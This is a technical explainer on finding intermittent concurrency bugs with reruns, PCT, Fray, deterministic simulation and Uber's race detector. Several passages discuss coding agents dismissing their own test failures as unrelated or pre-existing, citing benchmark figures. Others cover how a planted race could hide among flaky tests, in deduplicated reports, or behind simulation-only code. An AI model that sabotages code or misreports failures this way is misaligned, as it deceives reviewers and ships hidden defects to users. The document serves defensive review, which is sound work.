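Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce 1,167 distinct failures that earlier researchers had recorded by running the test suites of open-source Java projects 10,000 times each. Most of these failures (737) appeared in fewer than ten runs.

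| Method | Failures reproduced, of 1,167 |
|---|---|
| FlakeRake | 136 |
| 10,000 further runs of each suite | 127 |
| 10,000 runs of each flaky test alone | 115 |
| None of the three | 920 |

FlakeRake reproduced only slightly more failures than the other methods, and each method reproduced some that the others did not, but the bigger difference is in reliability. When the researchers ran the tests again 100 times with the pauses in place, 107 of FlakeRake's 136 failures appeared more than half the time, and 93 appeared in over 99% of runs. Neither kind of plain rerun produced any failure more than half the time. Reliability matters in debugging because each attempt to find the cause means waiting for the failure to happen again. If a developer needs to see the failure more than about six times, FlakeRake is faster than rerunning the test alone, even including the time for its search.

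No method reproduced 920 of the failures, or 79% of the total. The researchers attributed 472 of these to temporary network or disk trouble, such as a failed download or an internet address that could not be found. Pausing a thread does not reproduce such failures. The original runs were also several years old, and some of the outside software the projects use may have changed since.

Some of the rest can be explained by a strict standard, which counted a failure as reproduced only if a method produced it at least three times. A failure with a true rate of one in 10,000 will appear three or more times in 10,000 runs only 8% of the time. Some of the 920 may therefore be faults that are still in the code but were too rare to meet the standard. A reviewer with a single failure in the log usually can't tell such a fault from a network problem that has gone away, unless the error message makes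 the cause obvious.

Delays also produce failures that might never occur in normal use. FlakeRake found 481 failures that appeared in neither the original runs nor the reruns, and 117 of them were timeouts, which a five-second delay can easily cause. Someone has to decide for each failure whether the timing could happen in practice.

Developers also use delays to make flaky tests pass. Rahman and colleagues built a prototype that suggested repairs for 12 of 20 flaky tests. In some of these tests, one thread read an object that another thread might not have written yet, and the repair was a pause before the read. The pause makes the failure rarer but leaves the race in the code. In a project that Lam and colleagues examined, two tests had a two-second pause that hid a race between threads. A developer disabled the pause with a commit message that began "Speed up tests", and the tests became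 flakier. Both edits have an innocent reason, so a reviewer who sees a pause added or removed near shared data should check how the threads are synchronized, whoever made the change.

### A planted defect among ordinary flaky tests

A planted defect is harder to notice when many other tests are unreliable. Leal and colleagues report that 16% of Google's tests have shown some flakiness. They took their Python tests from a 2021 study by Martin Gruber and others, who ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky ones, just under 1%. Of these, 59% depended on the order of the tests and 28% on the test infrastructure, so relatively few came from races.

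Gruber's group estimated that a tester needs about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky. This figure is an average, and 170 clean runs only put the failure rate *p* below about 1.8%. A test with a 0.5% failure rate, above the median in Lam and colleagues' study, would have a 43% chance of passing all 170 runs.

Concurrency caused 23% of the repaired flaky-test cases that Berndt and colleagues studied at SAP, or about four cases a month. That rate stayed fairly steady, whereas timeouts fell sharply after SAP replaced individual time limits for its system tests with a single global one. If somebody noticed and repaired a planted race, it would add one case to the usual four, which is too small a change to attract attention. The actual number of concurrency cases is higher, because the data include only those that developers had fixed.

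Grouping failures can shrink this background. The 810 flaky tests that Parry and colleagues analysed form about 45 clusters, with about 200 tests outside them. If each cluster has a single cause, a team faces roughly 250 problems instead of 810. Once the team has dealt with the shared causes, fewer similar failures surround a race that makes one test fail intermittently. But a race in widely used code could make many tests fail together, so a cluster is not necessarily harmless.

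AI agents that write tests may be adding to the number of flaky ones. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests by agents and humans in open-source projects, using a program that looks for risky patterns in the code. The program flagged the agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as the humans' tests. The agents used random values and files more, but used the waiting patterns that often accompany timing faults slightly less. Because the program only searches for patterns, many of the flagged tests may be reliable in practice.

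### Coding agents that dismiss failures

Coding agents also have to decide what a test failure means. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program over several stages, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests still failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it.

Some of these explanations were probably correct. The benchmark has hidden tests for each new feature, and about 166 of the 367 stages (45.2%) passed them. Even if the agent dismissed a failure in all of those stages, at least 155 of the 321 dismissals came in stages where the code then failed the hidden tests. This figure does not measure how many dismissals were wrong, because the particular failure the agent saw may still have been unrelated. The benchmark was also not designed to study intermittent defects, and "pre-existing" is a different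 excuse from "flaky". Still, an agent that readily explains away a failure that occurs on every run seems unlikely to investigate one that disappears on the next run.

This habit also makes sabotage harder to recognise. If an agent planted an intermittent defect and then described the failure as pre-existing, its description would match what agents in the benchmark said in seven cases out of eight. A reviewer can check the claim by running the same test on the code from before the change. If the test now fails in 5% of runs, 59 clean runs of the old version, in the same test order and on the same kind of machine, would be strong evidence that the failure is new.

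## Choosing the thread schedule: from probabilistic concurrency testing to Fray

In controlled scheduling, the testing tool controls which thread runs next, whereas reruns, added load and inserted delays leave that to the operating system. The tool can therefore try thread orders that the operating system almost never produces, and it can record an order that led to a failure and replay it.

### How few orders repetition tries

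The two threads of the shared counter, with three steps each, can interleave in 20 ways. In general, *n* threads of *k* steps each have (*nk*)! / (*k*!)ⁿ interleavings. Two threads of only 100 steps each have about 10⁵⁹ (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012, *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*).

The operating system produces some of these orders much more often than others. It typically lets a thread run for several milliseconds, long enough for millions of instructions, before switching to another, so a short test may finish without a switch in a risky place. Threads on separate processors run at the same time, but they start in the same order and run at similar speeds in every test, so the same thread tends to reach the shared data first.

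*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) measured how few thread orderings occur when a program is tested under heavy load. The test program had one thread that owned a queue of tasks and another that took tasks from it, with 14 events marked in the first thread and 6 in the second. For each pair of events, one from each thread, either can come first, which gives 168 possible orderings. Runs under heavy load produced no more than 20% of these, and no new ones appeared after 8,192 runs. The paper's own scheduler eventually produced all 168. If a bug needs one of the missing orderings, its failure rate under load is close to zero, so rerunning the test is a waste of time.

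### Bug depth

The 2010 scheduler relies on the observation that most concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few steps, so it doesn't try to cover all 10⁵⁹ interleavings. Burckhardt and colleagues define a bug's depth, *d*, as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it.

Suppose one thread creates an object and another reads from it. The program fails whenever the read comes first. This bug, an order violation, has depth 1 because one ordering constraint is enough to trigger it.

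A broken atomic step, in which two actions that should happen without interruption are interrupted, has depth 2. For example, one thread checks that an object exists and then uses it, but a second thread deletes the object after the check and before the use. The lost update in the shared counter also has depth 2, because each thread must load the old value before the other stores the new one. A deadlock, in which threads wait forever for locks the others hold, has depth 2 with two threads and depth 3 with three.

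The depth isn't always obvious from the code. In a variation on the first example, the creating thread sets a flag to announce that the object is ready, but sets it before creating the object. The reading thread checks the flag before reading the object. The program now fails only if the flag is set before the check and the read comes before the creation, so the depth is 2.

*Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic, 2016) defines depth as the number of events that must occur in a particular order, instead of the number of constraints between them, so an order violation has depth 2 and a basic broken atomic step has depth 3. The formula below uses the 2010 definition, and putting the 2016 count into it would overestimate the difficulty of finding a bug, by a factor of a thousand for a program of 1,000 steps.

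### Random priorities with a few random drops

Burckhardt and colleagues called their method probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT. The tester supplies the largest number of threads the program creates (*n*), the largest number of steps it takes in total (*k*), and the depth to look for (*d*). In each test run, PCT does the following:

1. It gives the *n* threads different priorities at random.
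2. It picks *d* − 1 steps at random between 1 and *k*.
3. At every step it runs the thread with the highest priority among those that are able to run.
4. When the program reaches one of the steps picked in advance, PCT drops the priority of the running thread below all the starting priorities.

PCT can trigger some failures far more often than a scheduler that chooses the next thread at random at every step. Suppose a failure appears only if one thread completes 22 steps before the other takes its first. A random scheduler has to choose the first thread 22 times in a row, which happens about once in four million runs. PCT gives that thread the higher priority in half of all runs, and the thread then completes all 22 steps without interruption.

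Suppose each thread in the shared counter example adds 1 once, so that *n* is 2 and *k* is 6, and *d* is 2. The thread with the higher priority runs first and loads the counter. If PCT picked step 1 or 2 for the drop, that thread loses its priority before storing its result, the other thread runs from start to finish, and one update is lost. If the drop comes at any of steps 3 to 6, the first thread has already stored its result and both updates survive. PCT therefore exposes the bug in two runs out of six.

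On this program the coin does better, triggering the failure in three runs out of four, because it switches threads constantly and the gap is only a few steps long. It does badly only when one thread must pause for a long time while another runs.

### The guarantee

For a bug of depth *d*, each PCT run finds it with a probability of at least

1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d*−1))

Suppose a bug of depth 1 makes the program fail if event *a* in one thread comes before event *b* in another. If *b*'s thread has the lowest priority, PCT runs it only when every other thread has finished or is waiting, so *a* comes first. PCT gives *b*'s thread the lowest of *n* priorities with probability 1/*n*. It isn't enough for *b*'s thread to have a lower priority than *a*'s, because *a*'s thread might be waiting for a lock held by a third thread with an even lower priority, and PCT would then run *b* before *a*.

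Each further constraint needs a priority drop at the right moment. In the deleted-object example, the deleting thread must start with the lowest priority so that the check comes first. The checking thread must then drop below it before using the object. In the worst case, the drop works at only one of the *k* steps, and PCT picks that step with probability 1/*k*. The choices are independent, so their probabilities multiply, giving one factor of 1/*n* and *d* − 1 factors of 1/*k*.

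The full proof compares PCT with a hypothetical scheduler that has full information about the bug and always lowers the right thread's priority at the right moment. PCT chooses at random without any information about the bug, but with at least the stated probability its choices match the hypothetical scheduler's, so both produce the same run.

For a program with two threads and 1,000 steps, the guarantee gives these numbers.

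| Depth | Chance per run, at least | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 million | about 6 million |

If a run takes one second, testing for bugs of depth 2 takes 100 minutes and testing for bugs of depth 3 takes 69 days. The third thread in a three-thread deadlock lowers the guaranteed probability of finding it to one in 3 million per run.

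The guarantee holds for every program and every bug of the given depth, including a bug that someone designed to be hard to find. An agent that plants a race can learn how the operating system usually schedules the tests and choose one that rarely causes a failure under those schedules. This knowledge does little to hide a shallow bug from PCT, because the agent can't predict PCT's random choices. The guarantee covers only schedules, so the test must still supply the input that reaches the faulty code and include a check that detects the failure.

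### How practice differs from the worst case

PCT guarantees at least a 1/(2 × 6), or one in 12, chance of finding the counter's bug in each run, but it actually finds the bug in one run out of three. The actual rate is four times higher because either thread can go first and the priority drop can happen at either of two of the six steps. Real programs often give PCT additional chances to find a bug because they may run the same faulty code many times in one test.

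Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times under heavy load and a million times with PCT. They also tried pausing threads at random. The first three programs do scientific calculations. Pbzip2 decompresses files, and Dryad is a Microsoft system for processing large data sets.

| Program | Depth | Failures under load | With random pauses | With PCT | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
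| FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| LU | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes | 1 | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 2 | none | none | 70% | 0.01% |
| Task queue | 2 | none | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | none | none | 16% | 0.002% |

Pbzip2 ran a million times under load without failing, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate under those conditions below three in a million, but it failed in 70% of runs under probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT). In Pbzip2, the main thread frees a lock and then ends the program. The bug appears only if another thread uses the lock after it is freed and before the program ends. PCT always makes the main thread wait before it exits, which satisfies the second of these two ordering constraints, so the bug effectively has depth 1.

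The measured rate of finding the bug in Barnes was slightly below the guaranteed minimum. A high-priority thread sometimes loops while it waits for a low-priority one, and under strict priorities it would loop forever. The scheduler therefore occasionally lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck, a step the proof does not include.

They also reduced *k* by counting only synchronization operations, such as taking a lock, and accesses involved in data races. Even so, a run of the Firefox browser had 38 million such operations and 12 threads. PCT found a previously unknown bug in Firefox while looking for bugs of depth 1. At that depth, *k* does not appear in the formula, so the guaranteed chance of finding such a bug is one in 12 however long the program runs. At depth 2, the guarantee for a program of that size would be one in tens or hundreds of millions.

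CHESS, an earlier Microsoft tool, works through the schedules systematically instead of choosing them at random, beginning with those that interrupt running threads least often. Its developers found that two interruptions were enough to trigger every known bug in the applications they tested. But Bindal and colleagues calculate that four threads of 10,000 instructions each have about a billion schedules with two interruptions. CHESS found the task queue bug after about 200 runs and the Dryad bug after about 1,000, while PCT found them in its 6th and 35th runs. That comparison is weak evidence for PCT, because the failure rates in the table imply that PCT should need about 500 runs for the first bug and six for the second.

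### Fray: taking control of Java threads

PCT existed for 15 years without becoming part of ordinary Java testing. Java programs run on the Java virtual machine (JVM), which executes compiled code and has many threads of its own, for example to free unused memory. The JVM also wakes waiting threads in an order that the Java program can't control. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that handles these difficulties and works on existing tests with one added line of code.

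As the JVM loads a program, Fray adds an extra lock in front of every synchronization operation and at the start of every thread. Fray's scheduler thread holds all the extra locks at first, so each program thread stops when it reaches one. Fray then picks a stopped thread that could make progress and releases its extra lock. That thread runs alone until it reaches its next synchronization operation, finishes, or has to wait, and Fray picks again. If no thread could make progress, Fray reports a deadlock.

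Fray leaves the program's original locks in place. Other tools replace them with imitations, which causes problems because the JVM itself still uses some of the original locks rather than the imitations. To control which waiting thread continues, Fray wakes them all, lets one proceed and sends the rest back to waiting.

Fray switches threads only at synchronization operations. If a program has no data races, the steps in between use only data that no other thread is changing at the time, so swapping two such steps in different threads doesn't change the result. Repeated swaps can therefore turn any failing order into a failing order that switches only where Fray does. Li and colleagues proved this for a simplified model of Java. Failures that Fray reports can also happen in the original program, because the locks Fray adds only make threads wait.

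### Benchmarks and slowdown

Li and colleagues compared Fray with Java PathFinder and rr on 53 small programs with known bugs. Java PathFinder executes the Java program in place of the JVM, while rr controls threads from outside, at the operating-system level. All three chose schedules at random, with ten minutes per program and 20 repetitions. Fray found 46 of the bugs, Java PathFinder 27 and rr 26.

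Java PathFinder could not run 16 of the programs because they use parts of Java that it doesn't support. rr also controls the JVM's internal threads, which wastes effort on thread orders that make no difference to the program, and it must restart the JVM for every run. rr sometimes needed 100 times as many runs as Fray to find the same bug. In the same time, Fray completed about ten times as many runs as Java PathFinder and 457 times as many as rr (both medians). Fray was 3.2 times slower than running the program normally in a loop, but this matters little if the normal loop would never have produced the thread order that causes the failure.

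The benchmark suited Fray in one respect, because the researchers replaced any data races in 28 of the programs with properly declared shared variables when they translated the code to Java. They reasoned that a developer would already have fixed those races with a race detector. Fray found all 28 bugs in these programs. It missed seven of the 25 bugs in the other programs, which came from real software, and data races caused six of those seven.

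### Bugs in Kafka, Lucene and Guava

The experiment on working software is more informative. Li and colleagues took all 2,664 tests that start more than one thread in Guava (Google's general-purpose Java library), Lucene (a search engine library) and the part of Kafka that processes streams of data. The projects run these tests regularly and expect them to pass. For each test, they spent ten minutes with each of several strategies searching for thread schedules that made it fail.

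| Strategy | How it picks the next thread | Tests that failed | Of these, involving timers | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Any thread that can run, with equal chances | 291 | 150 | 11 |
| PCT, depth 3 | Highest priority, with random drops | 323 | 198 | 9 |
| Partial-order sampling | Highest priority, with new priorities for threads competing for the same resource | 363 | 204 | 17 |
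| Selectively uniform random walk | Favours threads with more important steps still to come | 368 | 231 | 11 |
| rr, for comparison | Shuffles priorities across the whole JVM | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Java PathFinder could not run any of these tests. Many of the failing tests shared a cause, like the clusters of flaky tests that Parry and colleagues found. The researchers reported 18 different bugs, of which developers had confirmed 16 and fixed 12 when the paper appeared. Six of the bugs were broken atomic steps, five were order violations and five were thread leaks.

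Despite its guarantee, PCT led to the fewest reported bugs of Fray's four strategies, even fewer than random walk. At depth 3, the guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug in a long test is so small that it is almost no help in predicting what ten minutes of searching will find. Partial-order sampling did best, perhaps because it reshuffles priorities where threads compete, which is where their order matters.

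The timer column calls for caution because Fray lets any timed wait end at any moment, so a ten-second wait may end before another thread has taken a step. Java's rules allow this, but it will almost never happen on a working machine, and Li and colleagues found some developers unwilling to fix such failures. Excluding these failures, partial-order sampling still made 159 tests fail, compared with three for rr.

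One of the Kafka bugs had been in the code for about four years. A method that closes a stream first checks whether the stream is already closed and, if not, marks it as closing. If a second thread closes the stream completely between the check and the mark, the first thread tries to move a closed stream back to "closing" and the program stops with an error. A data-race detector would miss this bug because it involves no data race, as with the bank transfer that overdraws an account. Kafka's developers already had tests that could trigger the failure, but the threads had never run in the necessary order. Partial-order sampling was the only strategy to find the bug within ten minutes. The fix took over a week of discussion and a redesign of how streams move between states.

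The selectively uniform walk missed this bug because it needs a list of important memory accesses. Li and colleagues gave it 20 randomly chosen memory locations, while the test had 91 that several threads shared. When they marked the stream's state as important by hand, the strategy found the failure. A reviewer who suspects a variable could mark it as important to narrow the search, for example after an agent has changed the code that handles it.

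At ten minutes each, 2,664 searches take 444 hours of processor time, or about 28 hours on a 16-core machine if each search uses one core. Running them all is too slow for every change but practical before a release.

### Replaying a recorded schedule

When Fray finds a failure, it saves a file with every random decision it made, including which thread ran at each step. It also saves clock readings and certain memory-dependent values that can differ between runs. Anyone with this file and the same code can repeat the run and see the same failure, unless the program's behavior depends on something Fray doesn't record, such as random numbers or the contents of files.

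Replaying a recorded schedule makes a defect that used to appear once in 4,000 runs appear every time, so the developer can step through the run. A second person can also check that the defect exists without trusting whoever found it. If an agent has called a failure flaky or unrelated, a replay shows whether the code can fail in that way.

Lucene's developers recorded an intermittent test failure in February 2024. They couldn't reproduce it reliably, and several attempted fixes failed. The failing code hands out sequence numbers up to a maximum, and one thread could set the maximum while another was still counting past it. Fray found the same failure and gave the developers a schedule that repeated it. They fixed the bug about six months after the first report. *Concurrency bugs in Lucene*, published by Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, also credits Fray with making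 the failure reproducible.

Once a developer changes the code, the old schedule may no longer fit it, so confirming a repair takes a new search. Li and colleagues did this for the Kafka bug, running Fray again on the repaired version to look for new failures. A search that finds none is only probabilistic evidence that the repair works, but it is much stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary reruns.

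Reproducibility also matters for measuring how well AI agents handle such bugs. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* (2026), which the Columbia University laboratory announced in July, is a benchmark of about 200 real concurrency bugs from production code in Go, Rust, C and C++. Agents have to locate, reproduce and repair the bugs, and each bug has its own deterministic check of both the reproduction and the repair. Without such checks, an agent could get credit for doing nothing, because code with an unrepaired bug can easily pass a series of ordinary runs.

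### What Fray misses

Fray can be configured to switch threads at every access to shared memory, which would expose some data races, but this makes it much slower, and Li and colleagues did not evaluate this setting. They recommend running a data-race detector first. InfoQ's *Fray Detects Concurrency Issues in JVM Languages* (2025) reports the same limitation and adds that Fray now supports Java Development Kit (JDK) 25 and has found bugs in the JDK itself.

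Some failures can't be produced by any interleaving of the threads' steps. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0. One thread writes 1 to *x* and then reads *y*, while another writes 1 to *y* and then reads *x*. In every interleaving, the last read comes after both writes, so at least one thread reads 1. On an ordinary laptop both can read 0, because a processor may delay making a write visible to the others. *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory* (Margalit, Kokologiannakis and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why race detectors for C and C++ can miss such failures. The detector's bookkeeping forces the processors to synchronize, so the result disappears during testing and returns in production. Even keeping a log of memory accesses can have this effect. Fray can't produce the result either, because it runs only one thread at a time.

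Fray also can't reorder tasks that take turns within a single thread, as tasks in some Kotlin programs do. Li and colleagues ran Fray with partial-order sampling on nine bugs that Lincheck, a tool for testing shared data structures, had found earlier. Fray missed one because of this limitation. It found the other eight, but only after the researchers had written tests with the operations that Lincheck had identified. Lincheck generates those operations itself, whereas Fray needs a test that already reaches the faulty code.

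Fray reports crashes, deadlocks and failed checks. If a race makes a program return a wrong number and no test checks the number, Fray can run the failing schedule and report success. Before relying on a clean result, a reviewer should look at what the tests check and whether the change under review removed or weakened any of those checks.

### Simulating a whole cluster

A database that runs on many machines also behaves unpredictably because of late messages, full disks and machines that restart at a bad moment. Controlling the threads on one machine does not control any of these. The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, therefore built a simulator before the database. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the simulator runs a whole cluster in one single-threaded process.

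The simulator replaces the network, the disks and the clock with software models, and derives every random choice in a run from one starting number, the seed. The same code with the same seed gives the same run, so a developer can replay a cluster's run from its seed, just as they can replay a Java test from a recorded schedule. S2's guide to this method, *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, lists what a developer has to control: the order of execution, random numbers, time, and all input and output. If the developer misses any of these, two runs with the same seed can differ.

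FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night. In one test, the database holds records that point to each other in a ring, and many transactions rearrange the ring at once. Each transaction keeps the ring whole when it runs without interference, so a broken ring means that two transactions interfered with each other. Meanwhile, the simulator shuts down machines, delays messages and overloads parts of the cluster. One especially productive pattern cuts the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, over a few seconds, and then restores them in a different random order.

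An hour of simulation usually covers about ten hours of a cluster's operation, because the simulated clock can skip periods in which nothing happens. The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours. Nobody can check that figure precisely, because it includes an allowance for things going wrong more often in the simulator than in real use. The allowance is reasonable in principle, since hours in which little goes wrong are a weak test, as the XA/21 record showed.

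At many points in the database's code, during simulation only, it may also return an error from an operation that usually succeeds, or add a delay like those GE's engineers inserted by hand. *dst* (2026), a Go package published in August, offers similar fault points together with a replaceable clock and a source of random numbers, all controlled by one seed. In normal use the fault points do nothing. Code that behaves differently under simulation deserves careful review, though, because the same mechanism could keep a planted defect inactive during the tests.

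The simulator can only produce behaviour that its developers modelled. Several FoundationDB bugs arose because the developers overestimated what the real operating system guaranteed and built the same mistake into the simulated one. The simulator also doesn't reproduce the timing of real processors and disks, so the developers test hardware failures separately. Every night, they measure performance on real clusters, because slower code may not take longer on a simulated clock.

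The simulator also can't control third-party libraries that read the real clock or start their own threads, and a defect in one can go through every night of simulation without causing a failure. FoundationDB's developers have largely avoided third-party libraries for this reason, and in one case wrote their own replacement after tests with real faults exposed two bugs in the original.

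## Race detectors at Uber: reporting a race in a run that passed

Fray's developers advise testers to run a data-race detector before using their tool. A dynamic race detector watches a program while it runs and looks for two accesses to the same memory that no lock or other synchronization puts in order. It can report a race even if the program gives the right answer. The faulty code still has to run, but the two accesses don't have to happen at the same time. In 2021, Uber began running such a detector on its Go code every day, and found more than 8,000 data races in three years.

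### The happens-before relation

Most dynamic detectors use a relation called happens-before. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, define it for the events of a single run. An earlier event happens before a later one in any of these cases:

- Both events are in the same thread.
- The earlier event releases a lock and the later one acquires it.
- A chain of such links connects the two events.

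In a data race, two threads access a variable at the same time. A detector treats two accesses as simultaneous if neither "happens before" the other, meaning that no synchronization forces their order. If thread A writes a value and thread B reads it a minute later with no synchronization in between, the accesses still race, because the next run could reverse their order.

### Vector clocks and the check at each access

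A run can contain hundreds of millions of events, far too many for a detector to compare every pair. Instead, it keeps a vector clock for each thread, which is a list with one number per thread. A thread's own number counts its steps. The other numbers show how much of each other thread's work happens before the current step. The detector applies these rules:

1. When a thread releases a lock, save a copy of the thread's clock with the lock.
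2. When a thread acquires a lock, raise any number in the thread's clock that is lower than the one saved with the lock.
3. When a thread reads a variable, compare its clock with the clock saved at the variable's last write. If any saved number is higher, report a race.
4. When a thread writes a variable, make the same comparison with both the last write and the last read.

After each read or write, the detector saves the thread's clock with the variable. After every event, it adds one to the thread's own number. In the run below, threads A and B each add 1 to the shared counter without a lock. Each clock lists A's number first and B's second.

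| Step | Event | Thread's clock | Clock saved earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 50 | (1, 0) | None | No race |
| 2 | A writes 51 | (2, 0) | Last read (1, 0) | No race |
| 3 | B reads 51 | (0, 1) | Last write (2, 0) | Race, since 2 is higher than 0 |
| 4 | B writes 52 | (0, 2) | Last write (2, 0) | Race |

The counter ends at the correct value, 52, so any test of the total will pass. The detector still reports a race at step 3 because B's clock has a 0 for thread A, which means nothing orders A's write before B's read.

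With a lock around each addition, A acquires the lock at (1, 0), writes the counter at (3, 0) and releases the lock at (4, 0). When B acquires the lock, its clock rises from (0, 1) to (4, 1). B then reads the counter at (4, 2). Neither number in the clock saved at A's write, (3, 0), is higher than the matching number in B's clock, so the detector reports nothing.

### Why one run may be enough, and why it may not

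A tester needs about 12,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 4,000 runs. If the cause is a data race and both accesses occur in every run, a single run with a race detector may be enough to report it. Even if the detector makes the program 20 times slower, that run takes 1/600 of the machine time of the 12,000 ordinary runs.

One run may not be enough because an unrelated lock can hide the race in some runs, even when the program and its input stay the same. Suppose A changes the counter without protection and then takes a lock to write to a log, while B takes the same lock and then changes the counter. If A takes the lock before B, A's release and B's acquisition of the lock put the two changes in order, and the detector reports nothing. If B takes the lock first, the lock doesn't order the changes, and the detector reports the race.

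An older method, the lock-set algorithm, would flag the counter in either run, because no single lock protects every access to it. But it also flags accesses that could never race. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Chabbi and Ramanathan, 2022) describes Go's built-in detector as a combination of the two methods that relies on vector clocks for precision. The detector keeps a clock for each goroutine, Go's lightweight version of a thread, so it can report a race between two goroutines even if the operating system ran them one after the other on the same processor.

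### Uber's deployment

Chabbi and Ramanathan, engineers at Uber, looked for data races because they had caused hours-long outages in services that customers depend on. Developers who couldn't find the cause sometimes removed all concurrency from the suspicious code. Uber's Go programs were also highly concurrent, with about 2,000 goroutines in the median process, compared with 256 threads in the median Java process.

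From April 2021, a system ran more than 100,000 unit tests on the latest version of the code every day, with the race detector switched on. It removed duplicate reports and filed a ticket for each remaining race with the developer who seemed responsible. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed.

| | First six months | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Go code | 46 million | About 100 million |
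| Races found | About 2,000 | Over 8,000 in three years |
| New races per day | About 5 | 5 to 15 |
| New races block a change | No | Yes, a recent decision |

In the first six months, 210 engineers fixed 1,011 races with 790 patches, so about one race in five shared its cause with another. The number of open races fell while Chabbi and Ramanathan pressed developers to fix them, and rose when they stopped. By 2025 developers made about 1,500 changes a day, and one new race appeared for every 100 to 300 changes. Some of these were older races that appeared only when the threads happened to run in a different order.

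Many of the races come from very small mistakes. In Go, the symbol := creates a new variable, while = assigns to an existing one. Functions commonly store any error in a variable called err. If a goroutine uses = to store an error, it may write to the same err as the function that started it, and either can overwrite the other's error. In one example from Behrang and colleagues, the fix is to add the colon. The missing colon is easy for a reviewer to overlook and as deniable as a missing lock.

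### Why reports did not block changes

Chabbi and Ramanathan considered running the detector on each proposed change and rejecting any change with a race. They decided against it mainly because the detector doesn't find the same races in every run. If it finds a particular race in one run out of five, a single check before the change is merged will miss that race 80% of the time. If the detector then runs once a day, it will take five days on average to find the race. By then, a blocking check would probably stop somebody else's change, as happens with rare test failures.

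Speed was another reason, because the detector raised the 95th percentile of test running time from 25 minutes to about 100. The code also already contained thousands of races, which would have held up developers who had nothing to do with them. Warnings that didn't block a change would have avoided some of these problems, but Chabbi and Ramanathan expected developers to learn to ignore such warnings.

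They still thought that checking for races before merging would work better than filing tickets afterwards, because the programmer still remembers the change and has a reason to fix it. Uber has since begun blocking changes that contain a race its system has not detected before. Its engineers accept that a harmless change will sometimes expose someone else's old race.

If a coding agent plants a data race, blocking makes it more likely that someone finds the race before it reaches customers. With tickets, the code could be in use for days before the detector found the race, and developers took another 11 days on average to fix a race. But even a late report from a race detector is much more useful than a late test failure, because the report lists both accesses and the function calls that led to them. A reviewer can then look up who wrote those lines and when.

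Removing duplicate reports can hide a new race for a while. Uber's system treats two reports as the same if they involve the same two chains of function calls. It ignores line numbers because these shift whenever someone edits the file. A new race with the same call chains as an open ticket therefore gets no ticket until someone fixes the old race. This is a good reason to fix old races, even those that seem harmless.

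### The cost of watching every access, and sampling

A program under Go's detector typically uses 5 to 10 times as much memory and takes 2 to 20 times as long to run. Compiling it takes about twice as long. Few companies would accept this overhead in production, although threads run in many more different orders there than in tests. Several researchers have therefore tried checking only a sample of a program's events.

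PACER, an earlier sampling detector, finds each race that occurs in a run with a probability at least equal to its sampling rate. At a rate of 3%, a race has to occur in 99 runs for a 95% chance of detection. A service on thousands of machines could reach that number quickly, but PACER's work grows with the length of the run.

Al Thokair and colleagues designed RPT, a detector that checks the same number of events however long the run is. It picks random stretches of equal length from the run and applies the vector-clock check within each one. This produces no false reports, because whether two accesses race depends only on the events between them. For chosen settings ε and δ, RPT finds a race with probability at least 1 − δ if at least a fraction ε of the events would have to change to make the run race-free.

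Al Thokair and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. They prove that in a long run that meets the condition, a random stretch has at least a 2ε/15 chance of containing a race, or one in 750. By the same formula as for reruns, checking about 1,727 stretches gives a 90% chance of finding a race. The length of each stretch depends on the number of threads and locks. With 16 threads and at most three locks in use at once, each stretch is 28,000 events long, so RPT checks at most 48 million events. That is more than a third of a typical run in their experiments, but less than 2% of the longest, which had 2.8 billion events.

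RPT was tested 50 times on each of 149 recorded runs from 90 programs. On long runs, it was the fastest of the three detectors compared, but the timings cover only the analysis of recorded events, so they don't show how much RPT would slow a live program. It often found a race even in runs that fell far short of the 1% condition. RPT can't find a race between accesses too far apart to fit in one stretch, but in 29 runs where over 95% of the races were of this kind, it found at least one race 84% of the time on average.

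RPT's guarantee is of little use against a single planted race. A run of a billion events with one race would become race-free after changing only a few events, far fewer than 1% of them. RPT is also guaranteed only to find some race, and in a codebase like Uber's, with about a thousand open races, it would probably find one of those rather than the planted one. PACER's guarantee applies to each race separately, so it fits this problem better despite the extra work.

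### What a race detector misses

A race detector can only check code that runs. Uber's system depends on unit tests, so it will never report a race in error-handling code that no test reaches, no matter how many days it runs.

Timing faults can also occur when every access is properly locked. Suppose one thread loads a program's settings and another uses them, both while holding the same lock. If the second thread gets the lock first, it uses empty settings. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an order violation like this one involves no data race. The detector reports nothing because the lock puts the two accesses in order, and the detector has no information about which order the programmer intended. It also misses errors where steps that should be atomic are not, as in the bank transfer and the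 Kafka bug. A search through thread schedules can expose those errors.

Go's detector also watches only memory. If two programs change the same rows of a database in an unsafe order, it finds nothing.

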